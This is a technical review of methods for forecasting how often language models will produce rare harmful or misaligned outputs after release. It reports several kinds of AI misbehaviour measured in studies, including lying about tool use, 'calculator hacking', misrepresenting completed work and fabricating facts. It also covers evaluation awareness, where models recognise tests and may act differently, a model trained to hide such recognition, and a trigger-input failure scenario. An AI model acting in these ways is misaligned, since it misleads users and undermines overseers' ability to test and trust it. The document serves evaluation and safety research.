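The small constant ε prevents an infinite loss at zero, and α sets the penalty for underestimates. With α = 1.5, equally large over- and underestimates have almost the same loss. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss. The average over tokens also weights each loss by a power of r, so that a tenfold error counts about equally for common and rare tokens.

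With α = 1.5, multilevel splitting had the lowest loss for the 1-layer and 4-layer models and roughly tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition for the 2-layer model. With α = 2, Quadratic Logit Decomposition had a lower loss than multilevel splitting because it tends to overestimate, and the higher α penalises underestimates more heavily.

Importance sampling also did worse at α = 1.5 than expected from Wu and Hilton's ranking. This is probably partly because Wu and Hilton first adjusted every method's estimates to avoid infinite losses, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. An evaluator would not know those probabilities, so the unadjusted comparison is closer to real use.

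The true probabilities are themselves uncertain. For a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹, even 4.3 billion inputs contain only about four cases, which gives a relative standard error of 48%. The methods' errors varied far more between tokens, with a spread equivalent to a factor of 4 to more than 1,000. Evaluators should therefore not treat an estimate for any single rare output as precise.

It seems better to report the most accurate estimate with its uncertainty, and then require a large safety margin for the release, than to use the method that overestimates. A developer might prefer that method to avoid missing a dangerous behaviour, but the size of its bias varies with how rare the output is, and a forecast often informs several decisions. These results all come from models with at most 4 layers and behaviours of a single token, so the methods may rank differently on deployed systems.

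### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the elicitation probability p(x) of each test prompt, which they obtain from the model's outputs and not from its activations. Their method begins by converting each probability into a score:

ψ(x) = −ln(−ln p(x))

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, shows that the upper tails of many distributions approach one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, the Gumbel shape implies that for high scores

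ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

with a negative slope a. Let Q be the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, so that S(Q) = 1/n. Then

ln(1/n) = aQ + b, and therefore Q = −(ln n + b)/a

The paper prints the last formula with −b instead of +b, but −b does not follow from the preceding equation. Converting Q back gives the forecast probability, p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

As an example, suppose the top 1% of prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.0001, and the top 0.1% have at least 0.001. These two points give a ≈ −8.0 and b ≈ −22.4. Each tenfold step into the tail multiplies −ln p by 0.75:

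| Share of prompts | −ln p | Elicitation probability reached |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 9.21 | 0.0001 (measured) |
| Top 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.001 (measured) |
| Top 0.01% | 5.18 | 0.006 (forecast) |
| Top 0.001% | 3.89 | 0.02 (forecast) |

If a developer expects 100,000 prompts, the model should therefore show the behaviour in about 2% of its answers to the riskiest one. Using the sign as printed would change the forecast to 99%.

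The same line also gives a behaviour rate. The top 1% of prompts would contribute about 5.4 cases per million answers across all prompts, and more than half of those cases would come from the top 0.1%. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 0.1% is a single prompt, so most of the estimated contribution depends on the extrapolation.

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores, which they call the log-normal method. In the main tests, the behaviour was usually a fixed harmful sentence or a keyword within it, because the model's token probabilities give p(x) for these without repeated sampling. The table gives the average errors, converted from logarithms to factors:

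| What they forecast | Gumbel tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the deployment prompts | 50 | 250 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one occurrence, from 1,000 test prompts | 20 | 320 |

For the highest elicitation probability, 72% of the Gumbel forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For the average error to be 50, many of the others must have been wrong by a factor of thousands. The Gumbel method underestimated this probability in 34% of cases and the log-normal method in 72%, so a developer using the log-normal method would more often be falsely reassured.

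Measuring only a fixed sentence misses harmful answers that are worded differently, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt and counted those that contained a relevant keyword. The average error for the highest elicitation probability was a factor of about 1.5, much better than in the fixed-sentence test. But the highest probabilities were also much larger in this test, which limits how far a forecast can be too high. If the true value is 0.5, for example, a forecast can be at most twice that.

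Extrapolation can fail even when test and deployment prompts share one distribution, an assumption that new users or a newly discovered trick would break. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is of an unusual type that triggers the behaviour half the time. These prompts add 50 cases per million answers, about nine times the contribution calculated above. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of including none of them, in which case the ten highest scores would contain no evidence of them.

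### Measuring small elicitation probabilities

Tail extrapolation needs an accurate p(x) for the riskiest test prompts, and estimating it by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how often judging a prompt by one or a few answers is misleading, using 313 harmful requests and five open models. At temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

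To estimate p(x) with fewer answers, Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the answers instead of the prompts. They steered the model's activations towards unsafe behaviour, so that harmful answers became common, and sampled from this altered model. They then weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The steering must be strong enough to produce harmful answers but leave them similar to those the original model would give. If it is too strong, a few answers with very large weights can dominate the estimate. The researchers therefore chose the steering strength automatically, using a tenth of the requests.

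The estimates generally agreed with counts from 10,000 ordinary answers but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method also worked for estimating rates of flattery and made-up facts in two of the models, on 20 leading questions for each behaviour. The advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

The comparison can't confirm the smallest estimates. Angell and colleagues left out prompts with no harmful answer among the 10,000, and a single harmful answer is compatible with a true probability from about 0.00025% to 0.056%. For one prompt, the method estimated a probability of 5 in a trillion, and no feasible amount of sampling could check this. The estimate would be far too low if the original model had a way of giving harmful answers that the altered model almost never used.

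Small changes in wording had large effects. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make harmful answers more likely. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. An evaluator who tests one phrasing of each request could therefore miss most of the risk.

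The estimates can also feed a forecast for new prompts. If F(τ) is the share of test prompts with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For example, if one test prompt in 1,000 exceeds a threshold τ of 0.1, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new prompts does so is 63%. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their reworded requests to forecast the highest probabilities among the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. But they split the requests at random, so rewordings of the same question appeared in both groups, and the second group was only slightly more than twice as large as the first. If no test prompt exceeds τ, the formula gives a chance of zero, so forecasting for a much larger deployment would still require extrapolating the tail of the distribution.

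A developer could use a probe to choose prompts for this more compute-intensive measurement. Neither Jones and colleagues nor Angell and colleagues tried that. Using probe scores directly as p(x) would be riskier, because the ten highest scores are likely to include prompts whose risk the probe overestimates.

### Estimating from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton worked, wants to avoid sampling altogether. Its researchers try to calculate a network's average output from its weights and a mathematical description of its inputs. This is easy in simple cases. Suppose one unit receives an input z that follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Its average output can be calculated directly as 1/√(2π), or about 0.40.

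Wu, Lecomte and colleagues extended this calculation to networks with several layers in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). They describe the activations in each layer by their averages, covariances and higher-order cumulants, which measure departures from a bell curve. They calculate exactly how each weight matrix changes these quantities. For the nonlinear step at each unit, they use a series and drop the terms that become small in wide networks.

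For a fixed number of layers with n units each, the time needed to reach a mean squared error of ε² grows as n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof requires random weights, normally distributed inputs, a small enough error and polynomial activation functions. In experiments with 256 units per layer and the usual function from the example, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for networks with 2 hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient for networks with 4. With 8 hidden layers, the most detailed calculations did worse than sampling.

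The method was especially good at estimating rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of the network so that its average output became the probability that a value exceeds 3. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, the method's relative error was below 30% for probabilities near 2 in a million. That many samples would nearly always contain no cases. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the unoptimised programs often take longer to run than sampling.

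Unlike these networks, a deployed language model has dozens of layers with attention steps, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of its users' prompts. Wu and colleagues list handling inputs known only through samples as an open problem. Most importantly, the model's weights are not random. Training can make specific departures from a bell curve important, and the current method would drop them. ARC hopes to give the calculation "advice" about which departures to keep, updated at every training step, but expects this to be much harder than getting the result for random networks.

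David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for a little over a year, explains in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* why he became sceptical of its plan. ARC recommends his posts to readers who want to understand the objections. One difficulty is that a network learns some facts that have no deeper explanation, such as which surname usually follows a given first name. A method that calculates behaviour from structure would have to treat such facts as given, but still detect when something that looks like an arbitrary fact is part of a dangerous mechanism.

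Accurate estimates could also become wrong when the inputs change. For example, a model could behave well until it sees the factors of a number that nobody has yet factored. That input has practically zero probability under any realistic distribution of prompts, so a correct estimate of the probability of bad behaviour would also be practically zero, but it would become wrong once someone entered the factors.

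## Forecasts made from sampled answers alone

A developer can forecast how often a behaviour will occur without recording activations, provided the behaviour is common enough to appear in a sample of answers. The new model answers messages from recent conversations, graders check the answers, and the share that show the behaviour is the forecast. Williams and colleagues call this deployment simulation and have compared its forecasts with rates measured after release. To be worth using for such behaviours, a forecast from activations needs to be more accurate than this method or take less work.

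### Replaying conversations with a new model

Suppose GPT-5.2 is in use and GPT-5.4 is about to replace it. The evaluators pick user messages at random from GPT-5.2's traffic and cut each conversation off after the chosen message. GPT-5.4 then writes the next answer. A separate grader for each known behaviour measures how often that behaviour occurs in the new answers, and this rate is the forecast. An automated audit also looks for misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. After the release, the same graders measure the rates in GPT-5.4's real traffic, and the evaluators compare them with the forecasts to find the error of each one.

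Probes cannot replace the audit, because they need examples of the behaviour they are meant to detect. Williams and colleagues report that the audit would have caught "calculator hacking" before the release of GPT-5.1. In this behaviour, the model does arithmetic with its browser tool but acts as if it had searched the web. They ran the audit after the fact, and calculator hacking was fairly common, so the result is weak evidence that the audit would catch rarer problems.

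The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 20 behaviours, 11 are kinds of harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine include inventing tool results and falsely claiming to have finished work.

Forecasts for three releases give 60 pairs of forecast and outcome, but only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The researchers registered the first of these on 6 March 2026, before the release. They improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Later they found two mistakes in the figures for the other methods, and correcting them made deployment simulation look worse by comparison.

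### Better than difficult prompts, but not than last month's rate

Over the 60 pairs, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of this correlation arises because the rates range from about 1 to several hundred per 100,000 answers. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

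Repeating the old rates is the previous-rate baseline, and Williams and colleagues found no significant improvement over it (p = 0.66). These are some of the rates per 100,000 answers:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
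| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, but it predicted that fabricated facts would halve, and they instead became more common. The significance test gives common behaviours the most weight, so these two results nearly cancelled each other out.

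A forecast's factor error is the larger of forecast/actual and actual/forecast. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median factor error of 1.5 over all its forecasts. For GPT-5.4, the median works out to about 1.5 for both the simulation and the previous-rate baseline. The simulation's largest error was 21, on calculator hacking, and the baseline's was about 5.

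Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed most. It beat the baseline on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favours the simulation, because choosing behaviours that changed guarantees that the old rate will be wrong. Choosing them also requires knowing the new rates. Before a release, a developer can only look for behaviours where the forecast differs from the old rate by that much. GPT-5.4 had eight of these, and the rate moved in the forecast direction for five.

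The researchers predicted the direction of change more reliably when they compared a simulation of the old model with one of the new, because any bias the two simulations share mostly cancels. Across all three releases, this method gave the right direction for 84% of changes of at least 1.5-fold.

OpenAI's established alternative is a set of difficult prompts, taken from real traffic because they had made earlier models misbehave. The set covers nine kinds of harmful content. When the rate for one of these changed by at least 1.5 times, the simulation predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where they produced no unsafe answers from any of the models and so could not indicate a direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in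 seven. The simulation also estimated the rate better for six of the nine categories. OpenAI still reported results on difficult production requests for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, which makes sense because such prompts show how a model handles situations that a random sample rarely contains.

### Changed prompts or an unfaithful test

A forecast can be wrong because users of the new model send different prompts, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions of the live service. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by comparing three rates for GPT-5.4: its simulated rate on GPT-5.2's prompts (r₅.₂), its simulated rate on its own users' prompts (r₅.₄) and its observed rate (R). These are related by

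r₅.₂ / R = (r₅.₂ / r₅.₄) × (r₅.₄ / R)

The ratio r₅.₂ / r₅.₄ reflects only the change in prompts, and r₅.₄ / R reflects only the test environment. The two can offset each other. If the old prompts halve the rate and the test environment doubles it, the forecast is exactly right despite both errors.

The largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst factor error would have been about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the error on calculator hacking, a behaviour that depends on a working browser tool. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated answers differently from the live service, which they say they have since fixed. They also suggest using only the most recent traffic to reduce the error from changed prompts.

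A probe would probably make the environment error too. If its training labels come from simulated answers, it will learn the simulated rate of calculator hacking, however well it reads the prompt. Labels from live traffic would avoid this, but they exist only for models already in use.

The environment is hardest to reproduce for agents, which may call tools hundreds of times in a task. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. In a test on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model imitate the tools. They gave this model the original conversation, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Another model then tried to tell the real continuation from the simulated one. It mistook the simulated one for the real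 one in 11.6% of pairs without these aids and in 49.5% with them; guessing would give 50%. OpenAI has continued to use the method. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks produced about half as many serious warnings for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside auditors have no access to ChatGPT's traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. With 100,000 of these conversations, the mean factor error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. When two models were compared, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified the one with the lower rate of a behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared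 with 50% for guessing.

The uncertainty for a single behaviour is much larger than that average suggests. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the observed rate. The sampled conversations are also simpler than current ones. About two thirds had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

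Forecasts were worst for six behaviours related to tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for these as for the rest. That figure cannot be on the same scale as their mean factor error of 3.6 for all eight misalignment categories, because six of the eight are these behaviours. A few ratios with almost no cases on one side may explain the larger figure.

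If a model's weights are public, an auditor could also record its activations on the same WildChat conversations and compare a probe's forecast with the graded answers.

### Prompts that look like tests

Real conversations have another advantage over prompts written by researchers, which models can often recognise as tests (an ability called evaluation awareness). Williams and colleagues gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked it whether each came from ordinary use or an evaluation. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with 99% to 100% of conversations from traditional evaluations. Its written reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py.

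A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it answers. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was in an alignment evaluation in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones, but in 27% of tests for scheming. A reply to Williams and colleagues' forum post attributes the difference between real and simulated conversations to tool errors and unexpected file changes, which can make a model suspect a test and are less common in the simulation.

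A model can also recognise more than it writes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two versions of Claude Opus. When asked afterwards, version 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and version 4.6 identified 45.5%, yet unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Evidence on whether awareness changes behaviour is mixed. In one experiment cited in the paper, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, while another found at most small effects on the answers of open models. Even so, the news site Transformer reported in September 2026 that Apollo Research considered its pre-release tests of GPT-6 Astra much less useful because the model so often mentioned being evaluated.

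Activations also differ between benchmark prompts and real ones. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) computed a direction from the difference between activations for prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In all six open models they tested, this direction separated WildChat messages from an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But scores along this direction had almost no relation to whether the model mentioned a test.

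The direction may reflect the prompt's layout rather than a belief about being tested. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B to tell benchmark questions from user messages, then rewrote user messages as multiple-choice questions or formal word problems. The probe misclassified 94.5% of the rewritten messages as evaluations. After training on examples that varied purpose and format separately, it misclassified 7.2%.

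Donnelly and colleagues tested such readouts more directly. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it took a prompt for an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then used ten linear probes and two other methods of reading activations to predict whether the symbol would appear, based on activations recorded before it did. None of the methods did consistently better than chance. An evaluator therefore can't rely on current probes to find and remove the prompts that a model took for tests.

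These findings suggest that activations recorded on hand-written prompts are a poor basis for forecasting real use. This is an inference, since nobody appears to have measured how much such prompts distort a forecast rate. Suppose a model invents search results in 1% of answers to test-like prompts and in 3% of answers to similar requests in ordinary conversations. A probe trained only on the test-like prompts would learn from labels with the 1% rate, and adding more prompts of the same kind would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong rate. It matters little whether the model recognises the prompts as a test or just responds to their format, because the probe still has no examples from ordinary conversations. The obvious remedy is to record activations on real conversations, which deployment simulation already uses to sample answers.

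### What sampling costs

If nR cases are expected among n answers, the standard error of the observed rate is about 1/√(nR) of the rate itself. At 35 cases per 100,000 answers, grading 100,000 answers gives

1/√35 ≈ 0.17

or 17% of the rate, so a 95% interval runs from about 23 to 47 per 100,000. Reducing the error to 10% would take about 286,000 answers. Since the median factor error in OpenAI's forecasts was 1.5, a more faithful simulation would often be worth more than a larger sample.

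Grading takes more computation as the number of behaviours grows. If each prompt and each answer is 500 tokens long, sampling 100,000 answers requires the model to read 50 million tokens and write another 50 million. If 20 graders, one for each behaviour, read every conversation, they process 2 billion tokens, not counting their own reasoning. Recording activations takes one pass over the 50 million prompt tokens, and running 20 probes on those activations adds very little computation.

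If a behaviour occurs 35 times in 100,000 answers, a developer would have to grade about 286,000 answers to find 100 natural cases for training a probe. Those graded answers would already give the rate to within 10%. The probe therefore saves work only if the developer can reuse it before a model update makes it unreliable, for instance to produce weekly estimates or separate rates for many groups of users. Training on synthetic examples would reduce the labelling, but the probe might not transfer to natural cases.

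Activations could be more useful when each answer takes a lot of time or money to produce or grade, as when an agent works for hours or a medical specialist must grade the answer. Once trained, a readout from the prompt needs no simulated tools. But the outcome of a long task depends on many events after the prompt, so the readout may be least accurate on the tasks where it would save the most time and money.

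OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for this afterwards, instead of extrapolating the tail. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) made failures artificially common before estimating their true rate. With the same number of labels, ordinary sampling found no failures for most of its targets. But a correction can fail if the risky sample contains the wrong cases. Where the amplified failures had little overlap with the real ones, importance sampling gave estimates far below the true count, or far above it when one rare failure dominated the result.

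### Choosing which answers to grade

The most promising use of activations may be to decide which sampled answers to grade. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 35 of 100,000 answers, and a probe flags 1% of the answers, which include 80% of the cases. An evaluator can afford to grade 10,000:

| Answers graded | Expected cases found | Standard error, relative to the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 at random | 3.5 | 53% |
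| 2,000 flagged and 8,000 unflagged | 57 | 29% |

In the second row, the evaluator multiplies the rate among flagged answers by 0.01 and the rate among unflagged ones by 0.99, then adds the results. The estimate is about as precise as one from grading 35,000 answers at random. It does not depend on the probe's calibration, because every rate comes from graded answers. Most of the remaining error comes from cases the probe misses, so a probe that found more of them would help more than grading more flagged answers.

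Statisticians have developed this idea for labelling in general as active statistical inference, which labels the items whose predictions are most uncertain and combines those labels with predictions for the rest. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) explains that this can be much more precise than prediction-powered inference with random labelling if the uncertainty scores reflect the predictor's actual errors. To find new failures rather than measure their rate, *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) uses extra computation on prompts with only a few sampled answers.

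Selective grading is sensitive to mistakes by the grader. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) traced one failure of selective grading to wrong labels in a dataset of film reviews. Of the 45 examples whose labels the tested model gave the lowest probability, 75% were labelled wrongly. In the calculation above, one false alarm among the 8,000 unflagged answers would raise the estimate by about 12 per 100,000, a third of the true rate. A person should therefore check every case the grader reports among the unflagged answers.

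## Testing a forecast before relying on it

A careful forecast can still be wrong, because every correction for false alarms, new users or model updates rests on an assumption. Developers can learn how large the errors tend to be only by making forecasts and comparing them with the outcomes. No published study appears to have tested activation-based forecasts of behaviour rates this way, either on live users or on a whole population kept out of the training data.

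He and Jiralerspong came closest to testing a forecast of a behaviour's rate from activations. They forecast answer activations, but measured how well behaviour scores ranked answers to new prompts from the same catalogue, and did not compare the average score with the behaviour's observed rate. They also list as a limitation that GPT-6 Luna's labels were checked little against human labels. Williams and colleagues checked forecasts against rates in deployment, but made those forecasts from generated answers rather than activations. A developer with the same data could train a probe, record activations on the same prompts and score a second forecast, based on those activations, against the same outcomes.

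Medical researchers have more experience with this problem, because hospitals use risk models that others developed on different patients. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that one successful test never settles the matter, since patients differ between places, doctors measure things differently, and both change over time. A language model's users, graders and updates cause the same three difficulties. The procedure below adapts the medical advice:

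| Step | Failure that it catches |
|---|---|
| Compare the grader with people | The forecast is accurate, but for the wrong behaviour |
| Split the data by user, conversation and date | The probe recognises people, projects or events from its training data |
| Leave out whole populations in turn | The calibration holds only for users like those in the sample |
| Give simpler methods the same budget | The activations add nothing |
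| Freeze the forecast | Evaluators adjust it to fit the outcomes, perhaps without noticing |
| Compare it with live rates | The test conditions differ from the service |
| Repeat after a change to the model or system prompt | The forecast describes a system that no longer exists |

### Checking the grader

Comparing a forecast with live rates can't reveal a grader's mistakes if the same grader labels both sets of answers. If the grader misses half of all invented references, the forecast and the measured live rate will both be half the true rate, so they will still match. People therefore have to label a sample of answers themselves.

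For uncommon behaviours, the percentage of matching labels is misleading. Suppose a person and a grader each flag 20 of 1,000 answers, but only 10 of those are the same. They agree on 98% of the answers, although they disagree about 20 of the 30 that either of them flagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two labellers who each flag 2% of answers at random would agree on 0.02² + 0.98² = 96.08% of them. Observed agreement of 98% therefore gives a kappa of (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) ≈ 0.49, where 1 means perfect agreement.

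People disagree too, which limits how well any grader can do. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test in which seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia in 100 chest X-rays and all agreed on only 52. In another study, individual clinicians recorded anywhere from roughly 0% to 20% of their patients as using hormonal therapy. A survey found that the clinicians defined hormonal therapy differently and that some had asked about it more thoroughly. Two people should therefore label each answer independently, and if they often disagree, the instructions need revision.

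*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) gives a 27-item checklist for reporting studies of medical prediction models. It does not prescribe how to run a test, but several items apply directly to graders. Researchers should describe who judged the outcomes, how they kept those people from knowing the predictions, and whether the method of judging was the same for different groups. For a behaviour forecast, the labellers should see neither the probe's score nor the grader's verdict, and the sample should include every language and product that the forecast covers.

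### Splitting by user, conversation and date

All of a user's conversations should go into either the training set or the test set. A programmer who works on one project for a week may send hundreds of similar prompts, and a random split would put nearly the same text in both sets. Splitting by date as well, with earlier months for training and later ones for testing, shows whether the probe depends on briefly popular topics.

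Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found that 207 of the 969 test requests in a published dataset for predicting refusals also appeared in its official training set. The activation probe's AUROC was 0.94 on the other 762 requests and 0.93 on the full test set, so the overlap had not inflated this result.

A model can score well by using a shortcut even when no prompts repeat across the training and test sets. In an example from Van Calster and colleagues, a neural network for detecting hip fractures in X-rays had an AUROC of 0.78 on a random test set. When researchers compared fracture and non-fracture patients of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the priority of the doctor's order, it fell to 0.52, close to chance. The random split had placed images from the same hospitals in both the training and test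 sets, so the first test could not reveal the problem. A probe could similarly learn to recognise the system prompt of a customer whose users often see the behaviour.

The test must count the same unit as the forecast, such as answers or conversations. A behaviour that appears in 0.1% of answers would affect 4.9% of 50-answer conversations if it occurred independently in each answer, but only 0.1% if it occurred in every answer of the conversations it affected. A test that counts answers would give the same result in both cases, although users and the developer's support staff would notice the difference.

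### Leaving out whole populations

The most informative test before release imitates the real task. The evaluator leaves out one population, builds the forecast from the others, predicts the missing population's rate and then compares the prediction with its graded answers. Repeating this for every population is called internal–external cross-validation. Probe researchers have used a version of it for rankings. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Azaria and Mitchell trained a truth probe on five topics and tested it on a sixth, leaving out each topic in turn.

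For rates, *Summarising and validating test accuracy results across multiple studies* divides the observed number of cases in the omitted population by the expected number, and takes the logarithm of the ratio. Suppose an evaluator does this for six groups of users and grades 100,000 answers from each. The rates are per 10,000 answers:

| Population left out | Forecast | Observed | Observed / forecast |
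|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | 50 | 40 | 0.80 |
| Programming | 20 | 22 | 1.10 |
| Education | 30 | 48 | 1.60 |
| Customer service | 40 | 28 | 0.70 |
| Health | 60 | 78 | 1.30 |
| Law | 50 | 45 | 0.90 |

The logarithms of the six ratios have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.31. The average forecast is therefore almost exactly right, but a new population could differ considerably from that average. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, a 95% prediction interval for a seventh population is

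exp(0.02 ± 2.57 × 0.31 × √(1 + 1/6)) ≈ 0.43 to 2.4

where 2.57 comes from the t-distribution for six observations. The rate in the new population could be less than half the forecast or more than twice as high. Sampling error contributes little to this, because 400 observed cases determine a rate to within about 10%. An interval that covered only the choice of prompts would be much too narrow.

Spreads of this size occur in practice with medical models. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model that predicted deaths among hospital patients with Covid-19. Researchers tested it on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. On average, the observed deaths were 0.65 times the predicted number, but the 95% prediction interval for a new group ran from 0.23 to 1.89.

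The omitted populations should differ from the rest in the same ways as the target population does. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* gives the example of the Wells score, which estimates the risk of a blood clot in a deep vein. Its developers used data from outpatients in secondary care, and the score later could not reliably rule out clots in primary care. Leaving out one hospital at a time might not have revealed this. Likewise, a test on ten groups of chat users gives little evidence of how accurate the forecast will be for a company that runs the model as an agent.

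Every step that involves a choice, including layer selection and calibration, has to be done without data from the omitted population. Kramár and colleagues similarly set their probes' thresholds on validation data that differed from every test set.

### How many populations are enough

Suppose an evaluator makes forecasts for 20 held-out populations, and the 95% intervals contain the true rate in 19 of them. That is exactly the expected number, but it is weak evidence. If c is the true coverage, the chance that a new population's interval contains its rate, the exact 95% limits for c solve

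20c¹⁹(1 − c) + c²⁰ = 0.025, which gives c ≈ 0.751

1 − c²⁰ = 0.025, which gives c ≈ 0.999

The first equation gives the coverage at which 19 or more successes would be surprisingly many, and the second gives the coverage at which 19 or fewer would be surprisingly few. The intervals might therefore fail for one new population in four, or for almost none. The equations don't include the number of prompts, so the result is the same with 1,000 or a million prompts per population.

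With 38 successes in 40 populations, the 95% confidence interval for coverage is 83% to 99.4%, and with 95 in 100 it is 89% to 98%. An evaluator who wanted to be 95% confident that coverage was at least 95% would need 59 populations with no misses, because 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05. This standard is unreasonable because a method with a true coverage of exactly 95% would meet it only one time in 20. Requiring the interval's lower limit to exceed 80% is more practical.

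Gao uses the same calculation for alarms. To certify with 95% confidence that a threshold gives false alarms in at most 5% of harmless cases, an evaluator needs at least 59 independent harmless cases. One of Gao's four tests had only 23, too few to certify a threshold, so the monitor raised no alarms. Its false-alarm rate was therefore zero, which could be mistaken for good performance.

These calculations apply only if the populations are independent. If twenty customers use the same system prompt in the same industry, the forecast may succeed or fail for them together, and they may count as little more than one population.

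### Simpler methods on the same budget

A forecast from activations should be compared with the previous rate, a classifier that reads only the text, and a rate estimated from directly sampled answers. For a fair comparison, if a developer grades 20,000 answers to train and calibrate a probe, the direct estimate should also use 20,000 graded answers. That estimate will be hard to beat within the same population. The probe has a better chance where graded answers don't exist, as with future users, and the main baselines are then the previous rate and the text classifier.

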